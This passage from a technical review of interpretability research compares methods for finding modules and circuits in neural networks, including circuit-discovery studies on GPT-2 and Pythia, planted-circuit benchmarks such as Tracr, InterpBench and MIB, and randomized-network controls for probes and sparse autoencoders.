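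Saha and colleagues also divided the activations of pretrained image and language models into subspaces, but tested them by retrieval instead of ablation. In the image model Swin-Base, the nearest neighbours of a picture shared its artistic style 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. The ratio was only 1.1 when the search could only sort neurons into groups. Subspaces for syntax and meaning in language models showed a similar improvement.

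This shows that the information is separable, but not that the models use it separately. In each of the motion and colour networks, for example, a standard method found single directions that predicted the motion and colour signals well, but ablating those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Did the search find the modules or create them?

Saha and colleagues chose two tasks and trained a map to separate them, so the map may have created the modules. They trained only the map and left the networks unchanged, unlike Golechha and colleagues, who trained the networks themselves to be modular. But a sufficiently flexible map can create the separation itself, as Sutter and colleagues showed for unrestricted maps.

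The training objective differed from the final test, which is reassuring. Training required each subspace to contain enough information for its own task, but not that ablating the subspace would leave the other task intact. However, during training Saha and colleagues saved the version of the map that produced the largest intended drops in accuracy, so their choice of map was not fully independent of the test.

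Saha and colleagues measured the final scores on 500 new trials per task, which guards against a map that fits only the trials used to train it. (Similarly, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses 1,000 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it.) The index of 0.47 is still the best result from all the linear settings that Saha and colleagues tried, and new trials don't remove the advantage of trying many. But with 500 trials, the random error in an accuracy is only about two percentage points, so luck in choosing the best setting could account for only a few hundredths of the 0.47.

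The controls show that the method can fail:

- Random maps: in the motion and colour networks, maps that stretched the space as much as the learned ones, but in random directions, had an average index of 0.0009. The learned maps averaged 0.261.
- Shuffled answers: maps trained after the experimenters had shuffled the right answers averaged 0.010.
- Overlapping tasks: in the networks with 11 tasks, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the comparison of two stimuli from a version with a delay, and from one that required ignoring other stimuli. Even with the best settings, no index exceeded 0.052.

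The third control is the most convincing, because the search had the same freedom and was given real tasks to separate. These results reasonably support the claim that Saha and colleagues found the separation between the two tasks in the tanh networks, but it is less clear that they found the networks' modules. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, and each pair could give subspaces that don't match those from the other pairs. Before calling one of these subspaces a module, one would want the search to find it again from a different starting point or when comparing its task with a third.

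### Agreement and overlap

Double dissociation tests two functions at a time. Lee and colleagues instead propose a contract that a decomposition of a whole classifier should satisfy. They create one part for each class by learning which units to keep, without changing the weights, and the combined classifier picks the class whose part gives the highest score. The contract has two halves:

- Agreement: the combined parts must give the same answer as the original network on at least 90% of the inputs near a decision boundary, where the network is close to changing its answer. In practice, these are the 20% of inputs on which the network's top two classes have the closest scores.
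- Structure: the Jaccard similarity between any two parts must be at most 0.5, and each part must leave out at least 30% of the units.

They focus on decision boundaries because overall accuracy can hide errors there. If the parts disagree with the network on 2% of all inputs, and all of those inputs are among the 20% near a boundary, they disagree on 10% of the inputs there.

A trivial decomposition can satisfy either half alone. Copies of the whole network would satisfy the agreement half, while an arbitrary division into separate pieces has no overlap but may get most answers wrong. Lee and colleagues also found failures like these in practice. The table shows results for BERT-small, a small language model they tested on sorting texts into 14 topics.

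| Method of choosing units | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap between parts |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' method | 5.2% | 0.363 |
| Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.994 |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 38.0% | 0.989 |
| Ranking units by information about the class | 34.9% | 0.867 |

Wanda is a standard method for shrinking networks. When it removed individual weights, it had the best agreement in the table, but its 14 parts were almost identical.

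Only the first row satisfies the contract, and even its parts overlap slightly more than two random halves would. Each part keeps half the units, and a similarity of 0.363 means that two parts share about 53% of their units. Random halves would have an average similarity of 0.333. The contract therefore rules out near-copies but does not require the parts to be close to a partition.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be decomposed in this way and image models cannot. On small photographs, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small met the limit on overlap but failed on agreement. Removing individual weights could restore agreement in DeiT-small, but only when the overlap was almost complete. The paper gives no disagreement rates for the image models, so it is hard to tell how badly they failed.

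The evidence for a general difference between language and image models is thin. BERT-small passed on one language task but failed on the other, sorting news into four topics, with 21.3% disagreement. Both image models were tested on the same set of photographs. One of them was a transformer like BERT-small, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that image models spread information about each class over many shared features. That would fit the results, but the difficulty of the tasks could also explain them.

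The contract also does not cover necessity. It requires that the parts together can do the network's job, but not that the full network relies on them in the same way. One could test necessity by ablating the units kept only in one class's part, then checking whether the network gets worse at recognizing that class and no other.

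## When two circuits differ, do they compute the same thing?

Chen and colleagues found two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 that barely overlap, yet each does the task on its own. The model might have two separate ways of doing the task, or both circuits might be parts of one larger mechanism.

A further test favours the second explanation. Removing the first circuit from the full model takes away only 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, so if the two were independent, the model should still do the task. But accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. The second circuit therefore either needs some of those 96 edges or fails when the rest of the model interferes with it. Chen and colleagues also found an IOI circuit with only three edges. When they excluded any one of these edges, a new search still found a good circuit.

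Low overlap therefore doesn't show that two circuits work differently, as Méloux and colleagues had already found by listing the circuits of tiny networks. Two experiments from 2026 compared what different circuits in language models do, and their results seem to conflict.

### 75 circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. It should then predict the target. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band. The fifth mixes the bands in proportion to how often the words occur in ordinary text.

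The study used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three runs of ACDC for each model and condition, each with new words and prompts, produced 75 circuits. The table shows the circuits' average accuracy and the average Jaccard similarity between them.

| Model | Similarity, same band | Similarity, different bands | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy on its own condition | Circuit's accuracy on other conditions |
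|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 49% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 99% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 98% | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable. But even repeated searches within one band produce very different circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for a band. Méloux and colleagues found similar variation when they resampled prompts.

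Running one search per band on Pythia-1.4b finds circuits that differ in structure, with a similarity below 0.4, but do the same thing. Someone who ran only those searches might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently, a mistake Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization.

### Scoring components or connections

Whether two circuits seem to do the same thing depends partly on how the experimenter runs them. Suppose component A sends its output to components B and C, and both send theirs to the model's output. The model answers correctly only if all four edges carry their normal values. Suppose also that a search keeps every edge except the one from A to C.

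In edge-level evaluation, only the three chosen edges keep their normal values. The edge from A to C isn't one of them, so C receives A's value from an altered prompt, and the answer is wrong. In source-level evaluation, every edge that leaves a component keeps its normal value if the circuit contains at least one edge from that component. The circuit contains the edge from A to B, so the edge from A to C also keeps its normal value, and the answer is right.

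This credit can be large. Makou and colleagues scored the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The smallest gap was 22 points, in Pythia-70m. Complete circuits have less to gain from source-level scoring, since in the four larger models they already score 88 to 96% on their own condition at the edge level.

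Source-level evaluation is reasonable when the claim is only about which components matter, as in a list of attention heads, but it is misleading when the claim is about edges. Two circuits with different edges can score equally well because of edges that are in neither circuit. Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure.

### Testing a circuit on other inputs

If a model had a special mechanism for rare words, a circuit found with common words should do badly on rare ones. In the cross-condition transfer test, each circuit is run on prompts from the other conditions. On average, accuracy was only one to three points lower on those prompts than on prompts from the circuit's own condition.

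Circuits transferred less well from common words to rare words than they did on average. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on the two rarer bands, whose own circuits scored about 83%. Circuits from the rarer bands did at least as well on common words as the circuits found with common words. This asymmetry may be due to size, since the rare-word circuits had about 21% more edges. When Makou and colleagues repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement, transfer was also high, but the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

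They then looked for the part of each circuit that accounts for its accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, the universal core alone reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that a circuit shared with at least two other conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The universal core also contains many of the attention heads known to copy text. Some of these attend to the previous word, and others, called induction heads, use that information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In Pythia-1b, every induction head belongs to the core.

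Makou and colleagues also tested whether the remaining edges help only the band they came from. They added a band's edges to the universal core and calculated:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions ÷ gain on the band's own condition

In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band's own prompts and by 73.3 on the other bands' prompts, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70m. They conclude that edges specific to one band help all bands almost equally.

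That conclusion may be too strong. They define the added edges as those that appear in only one condition. Yet in every model the gain equals the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, and elsewhere in the paper they report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. So the added edges seem to include some shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, the result mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer, and is weak evidence about the edges unique to a band.

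In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, Makou and colleagues copied the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But copying worked best in or near the last layer, where the state may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms would pass this test if they encoded their answers in the same form.

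### Could the test have found a difference?

A test that can't detect different mechanisms would also make all circuits look alike. Makou and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, a case known to have two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first symbol of the prompt. Under one rule, the network finds the earlier occurrence of the last symbol and copies the symbol that followed it. Under the other, it looks up the last symbol in a table it memorized in training.

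Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers ruined copying but not lookup, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers ruined lookup but not copying. This double dissociation doesn't rely on circuit discovery.

Makou and colleagues then searched those six networks for circuits. Circuits for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between searches. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

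The transfer test can therefore detect a large difference. But one mechanism used attention and the other used MLP blocks, and the researchers excluded the one network whose lookup also used attention. Two ways of copying that used different heads in the same layers would be harder to tell apart, and that case is perhaps more realistic for a language model.

The other concern is statistical power, the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. For each model, there were 15 comparisons between circuits from the same condition as the test prompts and circuits from other conditions. Makou and colleagues estimate that these would detect an average advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points 80% of the time. Their estimate treats the comparisons as independent, but they come from only three sets of searches, so the true power is uncertain.

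They found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute it to how they replaced values outside the circuit, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced those values with zeros instead. But with zeros, the three largest models got almost nothing right, so their accuracy was too low to compare. In the smallest model, the added edges lowered accuracy. Only Pythia-160m allows a useful comparison, and its gain was 12.7 points for both kinds of prompt.

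With average values, no model had a statistically significant advantage, but transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4b was only 66%. The results are stronger evidence against a large average difference between the bands than against a small one.

### 15,840 ways to run one analysis

Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and mostly kept the method fixed. A multiverse analysis instead repeats a study with every combination of reasonable methods, to see whether the conclusion depends on the choice. One such analysis, from August 2026, looked for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. It started from the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems document how those systems reach decisions. Two competent analysts should be able to study the same system and write the same description.

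The experiment covered 15,840 combinations of seven choices, including the evaluation metric, the kind of ablation and the random seed. The plan was public before the main runs began. A fixed program generated a short statement about each circuit for the technical documentation, based on features such as the circuit's size and the layers it occupies.

Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and the other 52.3% were discarded. Many of the discarded combinations failed a threshold fixed in advance, and one of the software library's seven documented search objectives did not run on the task. The discards were uneven, so some metrics are overrepresented among the remaining runs. The results describe those runs rather than the whole range of choices.

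The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen runs give different statements. With many runs, it is very close to:

F = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of runs that give a particular statement. If three statements have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, F is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 62%. In the experiment, F was 73.2%.

The analysis also proposes a criterion for when a statement is reliable enough to file with a regulator. If the regulator tolerates disagreement from a share α of the runs, the most common statement must come from at least 1 − α of them. A 5% tolerance would require 95% agreement. The most common statement came from 41.1% of runs, so it would pass only if the regulator tolerated at least 58.9% disagreement.

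Circuit size accounts for much of this instability. The circuits had from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the statement includes size, so a very small and a very large circuit automatically get different statements. Using a single evaluation metric lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits of the same size lowered it to about 27%.

Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. The table gives results for five of the ten sizes.

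| Edges in the circuit | Number of discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

When compared at equal size, which is fairer than mixing sizes, discovered circuits were more consistent on average than random ones. Across all ten sizes, weighted by the number of pairs at each size, the flip rate was 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones. Random circuits looked more consistent when all sizes were mixed together, because those with at least 1,000 edges always gave the same statement.

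Even this average can mislead, because 89% of the same-size pairs are between circuits with either 10 or 10,000 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, discovered circuits are less consistent than random ones. That doesn't make the random circuits better, because random circuits of that size probably have edges in every layer, which makes their descriptions consistent but uninformative.

The median similarity between two circuits was 4%, but this is very weak evidence that the circuits are separate, because a difference in size alone limits how similar two circuits can be. A circuit with 10 edges can't have a similarity above 0.1% with one that has 10,000. Given the number of circuits of each size, the median over all pairs would be only about 5% even if every smaller circuit were entirely inside every larger one.

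### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

The multiverse analysis also compared what the circuits do, by checking whether they were right or wrong on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average. Some of this agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. They agree on 82% of prompts, but kappa is 0. If they make exactly the same mistakes, kappa is 1.

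In the experiment, kappa was 0.015, which means the circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts barely more often than chance would predict. The analysis presents this as an answer to Makou and colleagues, because interchangeable versions of one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

This argument doesn't work for the smallest circuits. Accuracy ranged from 51% at the smallest sizes to 95% at the largest, and guessing between two names gives 50%. A third of all the circuits have only ten edges and barely do the task, so they can't show whether GPT-2 does it in more than one way.

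Kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, even in the larger circuits. But if two circuits are each 95% accurate, kappa depends almost entirely on whether their few mistakes coincide. When the full model answers correctly and a circuit doesn't, the mistake comes from what the search left out. Two circuits could therefore share the main mechanism but mostly fail on different prompts because they lack different minor edges.

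Makou and colleagues' data support this reading. Their circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for those from different bands. Circuits from the same band still transferred almost perfectly between searches, so circuits can transfer well even when kappa is low.

Circuits from the same band had the lower kappa, which is odd, possibly because each search had its own test prompts. If the comparison paired prompts by their position in each test set, the circuits' mistakes could coincide only by chance. The better comparison would then be the kappa of 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands, which is clearly higher than any value in the GPT-2 experiment. Kappa is not strong evidence for either side until someone computes it on identical prompts.

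### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results can both be right.

| | Pythia experiment | GPT-2 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a word after a repeated sequence | Choosing between two names |
| What varied | Mainly word frequency | Seven choices of method |
| Circuit size | Similar within each model | From 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | 88 to 96% on average in the four larger models | 51 to 95%, where guessing gives 50% |
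| Main test of function | Does a circuit work on another condition's prompts? | Do two circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts? |

Size and accuracy explain much of the apparent conflict. The Pythia circuits were all reasonably good and had similar sizes within each model, while many of the GPT-2 circuits barely worked. The search method also matters. When Makou and colleagues ranked edges with the gradient-based EAP-IG and kept as many as ACDC (circuits) had, the resulting circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. With up to five times as many edges, the gradient-based circuits worked better and again showed little advantage on their own band.

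Size and accuracy don't explain the low kappa among the largest GPT-2 circuits. The ablation settings might, since the same circuit can make different mistakes depending on whether the values around it are set to zero or taken from another prompt. The model might also handle different sentences differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for one sentence pattern that made the model choose the wrong verb in another. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the sentence pattern, so their results don't rule out real differences between patterns.

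A search may find different circuits because it is noisy, because a single mechanism contains several small circuits that are each sufficient, or because the model has several independent mechanisms. Makou and colleagues consider their evidence direct support for the first two explanations but only consistent with the third. Removing any one of their 75 circuits lowered accuracy to almost zero, even though many edges of the other circuits remained. This suggests that the circuits depend on common parts, although removing a circuit can also disrupt a separate mechanism outside it.

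An experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small could separate these explanations:

1. Find circuits with many combinations of methods, and repeat each search several times with the same settings.
2. Score every circuit at the edge level, on the same prompts and with the same kind of ablation.
3. Keep only circuits of similar size that recover at least 90% of the full model's accuracy.
4. Compare how strongly each circuit prefers one name over the other on each prompt, which provides more information than whether the answer is right.
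5. Test each circuit on sentence patterns that the search did not use.

If the circuits share a mechanism, circuits found by different methods should agree about as closely as circuits found by repeated searches with one method, and they should transfer equally well. If there are several mechanisms, the circuits should fall into groups that agree internally but not with each other, and transfer between groups should fail. Removing one group's circuits should also leave the other groups working. The experimenters should run the same procedure on a network known to contain two similar mechanisms, to check that the procedure can distinguish them.

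A smaller version of the multiverse analysis is planned, with 924 combinations on Pythia-160m. It would show whether the flip rate is also high in another model. But it uses the same choices with fewer random seeds, so it won't separate the effects of circuit size and accuracy from real differences in mechanism.

### Reporting more than one circuit

Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Researchers can then keep the edges that appear in most runs. In the Pythia experiment, 57 to 82% of universal-core edges appeared in all three searches, compared with 1 to 2% of the edges found in only one condition.

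Majority voting can go wrong when parts are interchangeable. Suppose a network needs any one of three edges and each search keeps one of them at random. In three searches, there is a 22% chance that each keeps a different edge. No edge gets a majority, and the combined circuit fails even though every original circuit worked. Something similar may explain why the universal core in Pythia-1.4b, which includes only edges that appear in every condition, did so badly alone. Researchers should test the combined circuit again and, if it fails, look for groups of edges that can replace one another.

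Makou and colleagues report that combining searches raised accuracy by about five points. They credit the gain to majority voting in one part of the paper, but in another they credit it to keeping all edges from every search. The second method could raise accuracy just by making the circuit larger, so a comparison should also control for size.

Researchers should report an overlap score together with the sizes of both circuits and the overlap between repeated searches. Before concluding that two circuits are different mechanisms, they should test each on the other's inputs. If they base a claim on a circuit, they should also report how many runs support the claim and how many they discarded.

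Running thousands of searches isn't always practical. Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, including the search for suitable thresholds. A small set of runs can still be useful if it varies the choices most likely to change the conclusion, such as the evaluation metric, the kind of ablation and the sentence pattern.

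## Controlled tests on networks whose structure is known

Researchers can also test a decomposition method on a network whose modules they know. In a positive control, they build or train a network to contain certain modules and check whether the method finds them. Makou and colleagues did this with their networks that copied under one rule and looked up answers under another. In a negative control, they run the method on a network that should have no modules, as Filan and colleagues did with shuffled weights.

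### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations work on each position in the text separately, as an MLP block does. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

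One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. It marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Turn each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
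4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Join the parts, giving each variable its own dimensions in the model's shared running total.
6. Convert the result into ordinary weight matrices.

In the compiled network, the running total has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the result. One MLP block and one attention head perform all the computation. Even in this network, the correct circuit depends on the question, since Miller and colleagues found an edge in it that matters under one kind of ablation but not under another.

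Compiled networks look very different from trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the running total into fewer dimensions. Six dimensions were enough for the program that counts x's. A compressed network that sorts numbers still got nearly every answer right, but its layers produced noticeably different outputs from those of the compiled network. It seems to store each item's target position as a single number, where the compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible position. After a little training, the known structure therefore no longer described the network entirely correctly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

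### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to implement known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new network, then used a method called interchange intervention training. This method runs the program and the network on the same input, replaces the value of a step in both with its value from another input, and penalizes the network if its output differs from the program's.

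On its own, this training doesn't stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Suppose a network should compute 3*x* + 2 in unit A, and its output is the sum of three units: A = 3*x* + 2, B = *x* and C = −*x*. B and C cancel, so the output is always right, and swapping A's value between inputs always has the expected effect. But if *x* is 1 and only B's value is replaced with its value from a run where *x* is 4, the output rises from 5 to 8. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also penalize any change in the output caused by swapping the value of a component outside the circuit.

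One benchmark contains 86 networks. 85 follow Tracr programs, and the other follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Training of the 16 main networks continued until every swap in the validation data had the right effect.

Even when the circuit is known, whether a component appears to matter can depend on the kind of ablation. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the values of components outside the circuit with averages or with values from other inputs had little effect, but setting some of them to zero had an effect. Training had penalized only the effects of swapping values between inputs, so a component outside the circuit could still supply a constant that the rest of the network needs.

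Gupta and colleagues then ran five search methods on the 16 networks. ACDC (circuits) clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that hides unnecessary components. Conmy and colleagues had not been able to tell which of the two was better when they tested them on circuits found mostly by hand. The gradient-based method EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

Two features of the test networks may have skewed this ranking. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, and this may have hurt the methods that rely on gradients. Their circuits are also defined by what happens when values are swapped between inputs, which is close to how ACDC (circuits) searches, so the test may have favored it.

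### One known circuit in a larger benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares search methods on several tasks and models. The models include four ordinary language models and one small network that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues trained to follow a known IOI circuit. For the known circuit, *MIB* uses the same area under the curve as Conmy and colleagues, and guessing should score about 0.5.

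The true circuits in the ordinary models are unknown, so the main score for these models is the circuit-model distance. The experimenter builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and measures each one's faithfulness. The distance is the gap between faithfulness and 1, averaged across sizes, so 0 is best. The table compares the two scores for indirect object identification (IOI).

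| Method | Known circuit, area under the curve (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, circuit-model distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores for edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing values with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
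| Similarity between outputs and inputs of components | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues scored on both GPT-2 small and the known circuit, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but the worst on the known circuit, where it did worse than random scores. Leaving out exact patching raises the correlation only to about 0.35.

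Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching scored low. It is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately, so it can miss joint effects. The first reason doesn't fit very well, since noise from using fewer examples should pull the score towards 0.5, not far below it. But random scores got 0.44, so chance alone may move the result by several hundredths in a network this small. The differences between 0.71 and 0.81 may therefore mean little.

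The conflict between the columns could mean that faithful circuits are often not the true ones, or it could be peculiar to this network. A benchmark would need many planted networks to distinguish these explanations.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new search methods entered by three teams, but its results table has no known-circuit score for any of them. Averaging the scores of several search methods worked well on the ordinary models, as did discarding edges whose effect changes sign when the prompts are resampled. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, the best distance was still 0.02, which exact patching had already reached.

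The best result on the benchmark's other circuit score, the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, rose from 2.30 to 2.43 for the same task. But scores above 1 overshoot the full model, so this increase doesn't show that the circuits resemble it more closely.

### A modular task does not guarantee a modular network

Training an ordinary network on a task with known parts, then treating those parts as the network's true modules, would be much easier but is risky, as *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) shows. In one of the paper's tasks, two outputs depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and two others depend only on inputs 3 and 4. Patil and colleagues trained nine networks to perfect accuracy, then measured how strongly each input was connected to each output by multiplying the absolute weights along every path between them and summing the products.

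In the three networks with one hidden layer, connections between the two halves of the task were clearly weaker than connections within them. In the six deeper networks, the test did not show this for both halves.

The measure ignores signs, so it can exaggerate a connection. If an input reaches an output by two paths with strengths 1 and −1, their effects can cancel even though the measure is 2. The deeper networks got every answer right, so the irrelevant inputs can't have changed any answer. These networks may keep the two halves separate in what they compute but not in their weights. A method that clusters weights would not necessarily be wrong if it failed to find two modules there.

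In another task, all the information passes through three logic gates and then through two. Networks with hidden layers of three and two units can learn it, but wider networks spread the computation over nearly all their units.

Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks, removing units first and then edges. They retrained the networks after each round and kept pruning as long as the networks could keep their original accuracy. Their clustering method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 pruned networks trained on pictures of two digits side by side. It did less well on a task that combined the digits in three logical functions, where it usually found a module for each output but rarely sorted the middle layers correctly.

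In the logic tasks, success also fell when subtasks shared more of their inputs. When a network had fewer layers than the task had levels, it merged several subtasks into one module. Pruning is a sensible way to uncover the structure of the task, which was Patil and colleagues' aim. The resulting modules are weaker evidence about the original network, because pruning and retraining may have created them.

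Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, were more optimistic. They also used pruning, but to look for subnetworks that carry out a task's subroutines in vision and language models. They report that models often have such subnetworks, and that ablating one can leave the others working. This doesn't contradict the results on logic tasks, since a network can contain separable subnetworks without dividing neatly by connection strength. But because models don't always have a subnetwork for each subroutine, researchers still have to test by intervention whether a task's subroutines match the network's structure.

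The nearest equivalent in software engineering is Shtern and Tzerpos's use of many simulated reference decompositions. InterpBench instead fixes one reference and trains a network to match it. Experiments can check this planted circuit, whereas the quality of a simulated reference is limited by the assumptions behind the simulation.

### Networks with nothing to find

A positive control shows how often a method finds modules that exist, but not how often it reports modules that don't. Suppose a method reports a module in 90% of the networks that have one. If it also reports one in 80% of the networks that have none, a positive result multiplies the odds that a module exists by only 1.125. If it reports one in only 5% of the networks that have none, the same result multiplies the odds by 18.

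*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that researchers should run interpretability methods on randomized networks too, and calculate:

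p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If five of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 6/101, or 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test needs at least 20 random networks for p to fall below that threshold, since the lowest possible p with 20 is 1/21, or 0.048.

One experiment used simple classifiers to predict from the activations of BERT, an early language model, whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but their results at each layer could not be distinguished from those for the same layer in 100 randomized copies. The comparison measures what training added, so BERT's layers can still contain information about sentiment. Even a randomized network passes on information about which words are in the review, and a word like "awful"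 is often enough to classify it.

A trained network can also outperform the randomized controls. In another experiment, a classifier predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The randomized networks kept the trained embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model explained clearly more, so training had added information about location beyond what was in the embeddings.

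The choice of random network therefore determines what is being tested. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the later layers tests what those layers contribute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting which kind of random network was used, but exempts exploratory work that only aims to produce hypotheses.

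### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. Some versions had entirely new weights, and others kept the trained embeddings.

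To score the features, a language model described each one from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the right ones. The scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. When the experimenters gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

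That last result suggests an explanation. A random network still receives real text and treats the same word consistently, so an SAE can find features that are each active on one particular word, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked how many different words activated each feature. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not in the randomized ones.

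Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have described the random networks correctly. If so, the mistake is using the scores as evidence of learned computation. They suggest that random layers either preserve sparse structure already present in text or create some of it, and they leave the question open. They also cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A score based on a specific hypothesis, such as one about the position of the pieces, may be better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones.

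### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control. For the positive control, they generated artificial 100-dimensional activations by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number of active features.

When all directions were equally common, an SAE design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, almost all the most common directions, although all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

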